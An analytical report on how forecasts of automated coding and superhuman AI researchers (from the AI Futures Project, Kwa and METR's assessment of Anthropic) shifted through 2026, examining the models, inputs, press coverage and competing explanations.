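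R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

f = 1/(1 + (H/(C × S))^v)

L is human labour, C is compute, S is software efficiency and R is the output of research. The first equation assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does 75% of the tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people. The second equation is the same rule of diminishing returns as in the AI Futures Model.

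The third equation is an S-shaped curve linking the share of tasks AI can do to effective compute, C × S. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises after that. Kwa based the inputs on other models and on asking people, and called them educated guesses.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
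| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further software gains (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Returns to labour and compute together (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of those returns | 12% to 35% |
| Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

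Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions: that AI ability does not grow superexponentially, that AI never automates all of the work, and that doing more of one kind of task cannot make up for doing less of another. One of his simplifications, however, favours earlier dates, because it lets more compute or labour raise research output without limit.

The median date for 99% automation was in 2032. By 2035, most simulations had research output 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start.

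This result depends little on AI speeding up its own development. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI can do 37.5% of the tasks at the start, and effective compute must grow about two-million-fold before AI can do 99%. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, as in early 2026, effective compute would grow 13-fold a year and reach that level in 5.7 years, around September 2031. The simulations gave a slightly later date, so the extra research from automation did not quite offset diminishing returns and the slower growth in compute after 2029.

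Even 99% automation has a modest direct effect on the pace of research. It gives each remaining task 100 times as many people, but α is about 0.21 at the midpoint of Kwa's ranges, so the direct effect is to make research only about 2.6 times as fast (100^0.21). Most of the growth in research output in the model comes from compute.

Removing the time horizon narrows the range of dates but leaves uncertainty, mainly about β and the slowness of automation, 1/v. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range for 1/v and a 240-million-fold increase at the slow end. At 13-fold growth a year, these increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. Kwa thought better measurements of how much AI helps programmers could narrow the range of dates further. A member of the AI Futures team doubted this, and also thought the model gave far too high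 a probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's forecast.

Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it down. His result gives this conclusion less support than it appears to, because his inputs came partly from the models he was checking and he could not test his model on earlier years, when AI had automated so little research. It does show that a model can predict a date in the early 2030s without superexponential horizons or a figure like 125 years.

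### How the press reported the delay

News coverage in January 2026 reduced all of this to one delayed prediction. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by saying that an expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. TechCentral.ie wrote that the predicted date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, pushing superintelligence to 2034.

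The 2027 and 2034 dates refer to different things, so the gap between them is not a seven-year slip in the forecast. The scenario authors had given 2027 as their most likely year, not their median. The 2034 date was for superintelligence, a much later milestone than the automation of coding. It came from running the model with Lifland's median inputs, which the model's website used by default, but several articles presented the results as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

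The Independent also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" as his explanation of the December revision. According to the AI Futures Project, he made the remark in November, before the new model came out.

In their January clarification, the forecasters said they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027 and still thought it might come soon. They accepted part of the blame for the confusion because they had not made their old medians or their new most likely years very prominent. They changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's and wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article.

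The newspapers' figure of three years matched the first version of the AI Futures Project's announcement, which said that full coding automation would come about three years later than in the previous model. The forecasters later changed this to three to five years. Even a sympathetic reader of the announcement took its main news to be a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and wrote that the forecasters had lost some trust by making such a large change. The scenario itself had also left room for doubt. Lifland told Filan in August 2026 that its authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely, but that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

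## Why did the forecasts move earlier again in April and August 2026?

In early 2026 AI coding agents improved faster than the AI Futures Project had expected, and its forecasters reversed much of the previous year's delay. On 2 April they moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August they moved both medians another six to eight months earlier. They based the April change mostly on METR's time-horizon trend. By August they were relying more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

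### New measurements and new judgements in April

AI Futures Project gave four main reasons for the April change. One was that METR had revised its test. Most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so METR added longer ones. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, showed a faster trend than the old one. Another reason was that new models continued the fast growth that had begun in 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added results for three of them, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in February.

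These results and a further look at the older data led the forecasters to shorten their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time. Both had used 5.5 months in December, but Kokotajlo now used 4 and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon required for AC from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's two changes mattered. It estimates how many months of ordinary progress it would take to get from a half-hour horizon to AC, ignoring any speedup from AI doing research.

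| Required horizon | First doubling time | Constant pace | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 75 | 42 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 66 | 39 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 54 | 30 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 48 | 29 |

The shorter doubling time alone moves the forecast 11 to 20 months earlier, and the lower requirement alone moves it 2 to 9 months earlier. Lifland's forecast is consistent with the doubling time having the larger effect, since his date moved just as far and the update mentions no change in his required horizon.

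Of these changes, only the new models were news about AI itself. The revised suite was mainly a better measurement of existing models, and the further analysis re-examined old results. The forecasters did not say how much each of these three contributed to the shorter doubling time. The lower requirement was a change of judgement. Still, measurements probably explain more of the April change than of the December one, which came mostly from better modelling.

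Opus 4.6 affected the forecast through both its measured horizon and Kokotajlo's impression of the model. Using both is reasonable if the model seemed better at real work than its horizon suggested, because a shorter horizon would then be enough for AC. If Kokotajlo was only reacting to the same ability that METR had measured, he counted that ability twice.

The forecasters also mentioned less formal evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue (the last month's revenue multiplied by 12) of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. Some researchers at AI companies were also still predicting automated AI research sooner than the forecasters did. The forecasters gave this little weight because many other researchers expected it later, but they pointed out that if nobody at the companies had thought AC possible by 2029, that would have been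 a good reason to doubt it.

However, the time horizon was becoming less useful. METR acknowledged that the new suite was nearly saturated by the end of February, and in May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecast that AC needs a horizon of a year or more therefore relied on extrapolation far beyond what METR could test.

### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

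Until August, the AI Futures Model used only the time horizon to set how much effective compute AC requires. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that this method had "huge weaknesses", citing long-running disputes over how long a horizon AC requires and whether the horizon grows superexponentially.

They therefore added two methods. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The other extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each gives a separate estimate of the effective compute needed for AC, and the final forecast is a weighted mixture of all three methods.

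All three forecasters gave uplift more weight than the time horizon or revenue. Kokotajlo gave it 49.9%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project post that quoted the model's website. The forecasters preferred uplift partly because they thought they had a clearer idea of how much uplift AC would bring than of its time horizon or the revenue it would earn. They also expected uplift to grow more nearly exponentially than the time horizon as effective compute increases, so the shape of the curve matters less. The time horizon's main advantage is that it is easier to measure.

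### The simple uplift model

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to a programmer's speed, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides. The simple model assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the AC level:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. This takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

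Estimates of the current uplift varied widely. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as something like a lower bound. That figure came from a study in which experienced open-source developers submitted tasks and METR (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. With AI, newly recruited developers took about 4% less time and returning ones about 18% less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had avoided the study or held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. At the high end, an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and Kokotajlo presumed that the figure for coding alone would be higher.

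In a July note, Kwa (2026) suggests that 2 may be too low for Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that if each line was as useful as before, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' total output, which includes much work other than coding. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

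To estimate the doubling time, Kokotajlo started with two Anthropic surveys, taken seven months apart, that put uplift at 1.25 and then 4. Uplift minus 1 had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it had doubled about every two months. The second survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo acknowledged that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this would distort the trend only if the bias was growing. He chose 5 months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower than the surveys implied.

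The next table changes one or more of his inputs, counting from mid-August 2026.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |
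| 2 | 5 months | 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 100 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 32 | 58 | June 2031 |

The forecast date depends less on the required uplift than it did on the required horizon. Raising the required uplift from 10 to 100 adds about three and a half doublings, or 17 months, while raising the required horizon from one month to Lifland's 125 years adds more than ten doublings, or about 42 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. However, the current uplift is much harder to measure than the current horizon, and the difference between METR's 1.04 and Anthropic's 4 moves the date by 31 months. The uplift method has therefore shifted much of the uncertainty from the end point of the extrapolation to its starting point, where better data could reduce it.

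### From uplift to doing without programmers

The full model gives an earlier date than the simple one. With Kokotajlo's settings, its uplift version has a median of October 2027 and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031, according to the website figures that the same reader quoted. That median is seven months earlier than the simple model's date of May 2028, even though AC requires a higher uplift in the full model's median case, about 32 compared with 20. Kokotajlo had chosen 20 for the simple model to allow for AI doing some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

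The full model is faster mainly because uplift accelerates as the last tasks are automated. By Amdahl's law, automating 90% of the coding makes the whole job 10 times faster, and automating another 5% makes it 20 times faster. The automated share rises to 100% in the model because AI Futures Project thought it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. AI's contribution to research also makes effective compute grow faster as AC approaches.

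This example also shows a weakness of the method. If all the uplift came from handing tasks over to AI, a company with an uplift of 20 would still need people for 5% of its coding. One reader of the August post asked how any speedup of human programmers could show that a company was ready to fire all of them, since a multiplier applied to zero programmers gives zero. Another commenter in the AI Futures Project thread answered that AI is already gradually taking over the work, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how close it is to doing everything. The first reader was only partly persuaded, and suggested that top programmers might get far beyond an uplift of 32 before any manager could ask an AI for a finished system.

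Because the transition is gradual, rising uplift is good evidence that AC is getting closer. But the remaining tasks may be unusually hard, in which case uplift would level off before AC. A parameter in the full model sets whether AI automates coding almost all at once or leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Current uplift is weak evidence about such a tail, because AI has not yet reached those tasks.

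### The revenue method

For the third method, the forecasters fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score, and the leading score was rising by about 15 points a year. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved AC.

Using the index instead of the calendar lets the model account for slower data centre construction or faster AI research. But revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and the share of its compute that serves customers, which the forecasters allowed for by judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. At that pace a tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months, so a tenfold error in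 the estimated revenue at AC moves the forecast date by more than a year.

Readers found this method the least convincing. One thought that much of the revenue in 2026 came from trial projects at large companies and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so revenue could keep rising even if AI stopped improving. Another argued that competition between equally capable companies could hold revenue down even as AI improved. Both objections are plausible, but they would shift the forecast in opposite directions, so they support a wide range of dates better than they support a later date.

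### How independent are the three methods?

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave almost the same date. He found this striking, and it made him slightly more confident because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. AI Futures Project added a note that the forecasters might still have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. The forecasters had tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

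The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute needed for AC, so an error elsewhere in the model, such as in its assumptions about growth in compute and staff, would affect all three dates. Their data are also related, because coding agents that became much more useful in early 2026 would raise the time horizon, uplift and revenue together. All three measures could be misleading in the same way if the remaining obstacles to AC were different from those the agents had already overcome.

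Comparing the forecasters is a better test. They used the same model and methods, but their overall medians in August were more than two years apart, with Kokotajlo's the earliest and Lifland's the latest. Who made the forecast therefore mattered more than which method they used, at least for Kokotajlo. In a stronger test, different people would choose the inputs for each method without seeing one another's answers.

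### The August adjustments and the new condition

The forecasters also adjusted the model's output differently. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier, while Lifland moved his later, again mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He allowed less for mistakes than in April 2025 because the new model was better tested.

Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He saw reasons to expect AC sooner, such as early results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on some tasks. But he also thought AI systems' judgement and reliability might improve more slowly than their technical skill, which could limit uplift.

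Two corrections to the model slowed the progress it predicted. The forecasters had been treating the current pace of progress as if people were producing all of it, when AI was already contributing noticeably, and this had made the predicted date for AC too early. They also added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which mainly affects progress after AC. A reader of the new charts noticed that Kokotajlo's probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%, even though his median for AC had moved earlier.

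The August update also makes it clearer that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The supplementary material had previously implied that the forecasters adjusted for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of them had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. Part of the change since April may therefore come from the forecasters answering a slightly different question. A forecast of when AC will actually arrive would also need to allow for deliberate delays, which would put each forecaster's median later than the published one. AI Futures Project published its next update on 10 November, less than three months later.

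### Grading AI 2027 against events

Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier because of a separate check of AI 2027 against what had happened since. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published the first such check in February, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast events were moving compared with the story. If an event comes eight months into the story but takes 12 months in reality, the pace is about 67%.

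Overall they put progress up to the end of 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The table shows some of the comparisons behind this figure.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, compared with a typical model path to March 2027 | | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
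| METR's 80% time horizon, compared with the published graph | | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The time-horizon rows differ because of the error in the published graph, so progress was on schedule by one measure and a third slower than predicted by the other. Compute grew mostly on schedule, although the forecasters thought no company had completed a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. They judged most of the descriptive predictions accurate, but the race was closer than in the story, where OpenBrain led by three to nine months. The leading American companies were zero to two months apart.

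The overall figure depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. They grouped them by subject and averaged the groups, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and would otherwise have dominated the result.

### The low score for uplift

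The lowest score was for the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research, known in the April 2025 models as the progress multiplier. The forecasters estimated that it had progressed at only 17% of the predicted pace. The blogger Steve Newman argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and that the 65% average obscured it by mixing in benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. But he noted that the companies' revenues and valuations scored much higher, at 80%.

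Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was misleading. Nobody can observe this multiplier directly, and after publishing AI 2027 they had lowered their estimate for April 2025, partly because METR had found that AI tools slowed some programmers down. In the comments on the AI Futures Project post, they said their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. They thought the multiplier had risen about as steeply as predicted, but from a lower starting point.

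Suppose they had predicted that the multiplier would rise from 1.2 to 1.4, and it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.25. The increase is the same, but measured from 1.2 it looks only a quarter as large. If the multiplier minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo later assumed for coding uplift, going from 1.25 to 1.4 takes three or four more months. So the low score probably represents a delay of months, and Newman corrected his post after the exchange. But his objection to the average still holds, because someone who cares mainly about automated research has little reason to weight data centres as heavily as uplift, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's own alternative averages already ranged from 58% to 84%.

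### The August grading

By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. More data had come in, and revenue was now ahead of the story. But the forecasters had also removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, had been a clear miss, so part of the improvement may come from leaving it out. They also removed the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been on schedule, so the net effect of the removals is unclear.

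The forecasters thought the story's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but its account of mid-2026 less so. In the story, China's government recognizes the importance of AI, brings its companies' projects together and makes acquiring compute a high priority. The forecasters saw no sign of this. OpenBrain's security in the story is also good enough by then to resist major criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees, and they doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had met that standard. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen. This error has little bearing on the date of AC, because public attention does not make AI improve faster.

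The forecasters converted the pace into a date by dividing the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 by 0.75. This gave 28 months, or about August 2027. A pace of 90% would give March 2027, and Kokotajlo noted that 60% would give early 2028. He saw this as further agreement with his other methods.

The calculation assumes that events will continue at the same fraction of the story's pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they corrected for this. At a pace of 65%, simple division put the automation of coding in late 2027, and the correction moved it to mid-2028. The August calculation left out this correction, so its date is probably too early even if the 75% figure is right.

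## Did the evidence of November 2026 bring the date back to 2027?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would likely arrive during 2027 unless development was deliberately slowed by a lot. They called METR's assessment their biggest single source of evidence. The takeoff forecast of April 2025 had put SAR in July 2027, so the new forecast roughly restored the timetable of AI 2027.

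### METR's access to Anthropic

The METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training compute, staffing and AI usage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. However, it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models themselves, as Lorica pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

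Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose any redactions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark analysis but must take METR's explanation of the acceleration largely on trust.

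The visit also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of its progress. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate in the private version was a speedup just below a factor of two. The company considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

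The difference mattered because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of the pace of progress. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

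### How METR measured the pace

The public part of METR's case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how one analyses the benchmarks, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration was smaller than 1.9, but a difference in tuning would not by itself cast doubt on the figure for Anthropic.

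Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, to about 1.9.

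METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, and may not hold for messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

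### From twice as fast to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures implied that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Arithmetic gives about the same number. If progress is twice as fast and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Starting from the measured pace of 1.9, the two calculations give 1.72 and 1.67. But METR's range is wide. With the same 80% share, AI alone would make progress about 1.2 times as fast if the overall pace were 1.3, and between 2.4 and 2.6 times as fast if it were 3.

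The 1.7 figure is for AI progress as a whole. If software and training compute normally contribute equally, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in April 2025, software progress has to be 2.4 times as fast as usual to reach that figure.

The speedup of researchers must be larger again. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that a doubling of overall progress would require software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. She then assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

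software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its usual trend, the labour input must rise by the square of the software speedup, a factor of 4 to 9. Because of diminishing returns, keeping up the new pace also takes more and more labour. Cotra thought the required factor might be about 10 after several months. She considered the figure very uncertain, though it was close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls. She compared it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth far more than having ten times as many employees.

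These numbers are far above what the forecasters had assumed in August. Kokotajlo had then estimated that AI sped up coding by a factor of 2, with the extra speed doubling every five months, which would give about 2.5 by mid-November. The uplift for all research labour should have been lower. Either AI became useful to researchers much faster than he thought, or METR overestimated how much AI contributed. Even his August distribution, the most aggressive the forecasters published, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The AI 2027 story did not reach that level of acceleration until five months later.

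### The new dates for SAR

In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. For the November update, Lifland and colleagues combined several simple extrapolations with a version of the AI Futures Model they had adjusted to fit METR's result.

| Method | Date of SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, fitted to an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | The August model is sound, but its faster simulations are the right ones |
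| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Taste keeps improving at its recent rate |
| Software uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Each point on the Epoch index adds more uplift than the last |
| Automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating |
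| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially |

The extrapolation of research taste is the most informative of the simple methods because it does not require progress to accelerate further. If Anthropic's recent progress continued at the same pace, it would reach SAR during 2027. This method gives two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs and the other does not. In the method based on index points, the later date comes from taking the staff's reports of uplift at face value. The earlier date comes from assuming that there was no meaningful automation a year ago, so that the whole speedup has happened since.

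To fit the full model, the forecasters kept the August inputs and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, AI had usually reached a high level of research taste by September 2026, and in the median case it equalled a median researcher's. These simulations also included the effect of further automation, so the result is at least five months earlier than the simple extrapolation. The date moved later when the forecasters added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the simulations that met the first condition.

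The forecasters could not fix one weakness of this method by adding conditions. If the acceleration came from something the model leaves out, the surviving simulations match the number for the wrong reason, and their dates are weak evidence of when the milestone will arrive. The assumption about taste is also questionable, because models did well on TasteVal but poorly on TASTE.

The agreement between these methods is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because METR's estimate, the staff reports and the automation figures all describe the same company over the same months. The latest date comes from the staff reports, which may exaggerate current uplift, but the forecasters also thought that uplift might grow faster than exponentially.

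### What a date for SAR implies for automated coding

In August the headline milestone was the Automated Coder (AC), and Kokotajlo's median for it was November 2027. In November the headline was "SAR in 2027". SAR is a much harder milestone than AC, though the two dates look almost the same. Lifland and colleagues describe SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

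A company with such a system would hardly need human programmers, since AI research includes writing and running experiments. AC should therefore arrive no later than SAR, and anyone who thinks SAR is likely by the end of 2027 must think AC at least as likely by then. Lifland's August median for AC was January 2030, so this implies that his median moved at least two years earlier. Halstead's would have moved at least one year earlier. Kokotajlo's could have stayed the same, but it probably moved earlier too, because AC normally comes some time before SAR in the forecasters' model.

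The simple uplift formula from August gives a rough estimate of when AC might arrive. Kokotajlo had assumed that AC would bring an uplift of 20. If programmers' uplift was already 10 in mid-November 2026, the extra speed had to grow from 9 to 19, a little over one doubling. At five months per doubling, AC would arrive around the end of April 2027. The 10 is Cotra's figure for research labour in general, and the uplift for coding may well be higher. A system that could replace a company's researchers would not necessarily meet the original definition of a superhuman coder, which also requires running 30 times as many agents at 30 times human speed.

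### Why the August model was too slow

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the model's inputs and the model itself, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates for change was the part of the model that covers coding by AI systems close to the AC level. Two of their other calculations are consistent with an error there. The simulations that matched METR's estimate usually had better research taste than the forecasters had expected, and the uplift from each additional point on the Epoch index must recently have been growing. A model could predict benchmark scores quite well and still miss the acceleration if it underestimated how much the latest gains in ability would help researchers.

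Mowshowitz thought the forecasters had been slow to accept available evidence. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least a factor of 1.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning about their own pace for some time. He was less surprised by the result than by how much it surprised other people, including METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

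Mowshowitz's criticism has some merit, but companies that sell AI have reasons to exaggerate how much it helps them. METR is independent and looked at the data during its visit, so it is reasonable for forecasters to give the same number more weight afterward.

### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but by 22 November he thought people were changing their forecasts too quickly. His main technical objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. Cotra's calculation and his own earlier one had assumed that experiment compute stayed on trend.

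Greenblatt's model estimates that if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in how much AI helped researchers. Tadepalli also thought a company would be foolish not to add experiment compute when AI was making its researchers more productive, because each researcher could then use more chips. He concluded that experiment compute probably explained about as much of the acceleration as AI labour did.

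His figure of 1.24 is large enough to contradict METR's guess, because if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, everything else together accounts for a factor of about 1.15. But it does not explain most of the acceleration, since other causes must contribute a factor of 1.53 to reach the measured 1.9. If all of that came from AI, it would still be well above the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year. The two causes would be equally important if each contributed about 1.38, but that would require experiment compute to have grown even faster than in Tadepalli's example.

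Tadepalli also doubted that AI labour could fill the rest of the gap. He found the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff implausibly high, and inferred an uplift of only about 1.3 from a survey at OpenAI, though he accepted that the true figure was probably somewhat higher. An uplift of 1.3 would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Combined with the extra experiment compute, it would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's result for all developers but is well below its result for Anthropic.

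The cause of the acceleration also matters for the forecast. A company can divert chips from other uses to experiments only until few are left to divert, and then it has to buy more. An acceleration from this source would therefore tend to fade, whereas one from AI labour could grow as the models improve. The two sources are hard to separate because, by Tadepalli's argument, a company adds experiment compute partly because AI has made its researchers more productive. Some of the effect of the extra chips would then not have occurred without AI. METR may have had evidence on this in the redacted material, but readers cannot tell.

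### Evidence from other companies

METR studied only Anthropic, and the evidence from Anthropic's competitors is less striking. Tadepalli pointed out that Google DeepMind had recently caught up on public benchmarks, though many observers, including him, had stopped considering it a leader. Google DeepMind's published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He argued that if AI labour now determined which company was ahead, one with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

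This is suggestive, but DeepMind might have caught up by using more compute or making better use of known ideas, and Tadepalli allowed that it could still be behind on unreleased models. The SAR forecast also concerns whichever company reaches SAR first, so if Anthropic is really progressing twice as fast, slower progress elsewhere would not delay the date.

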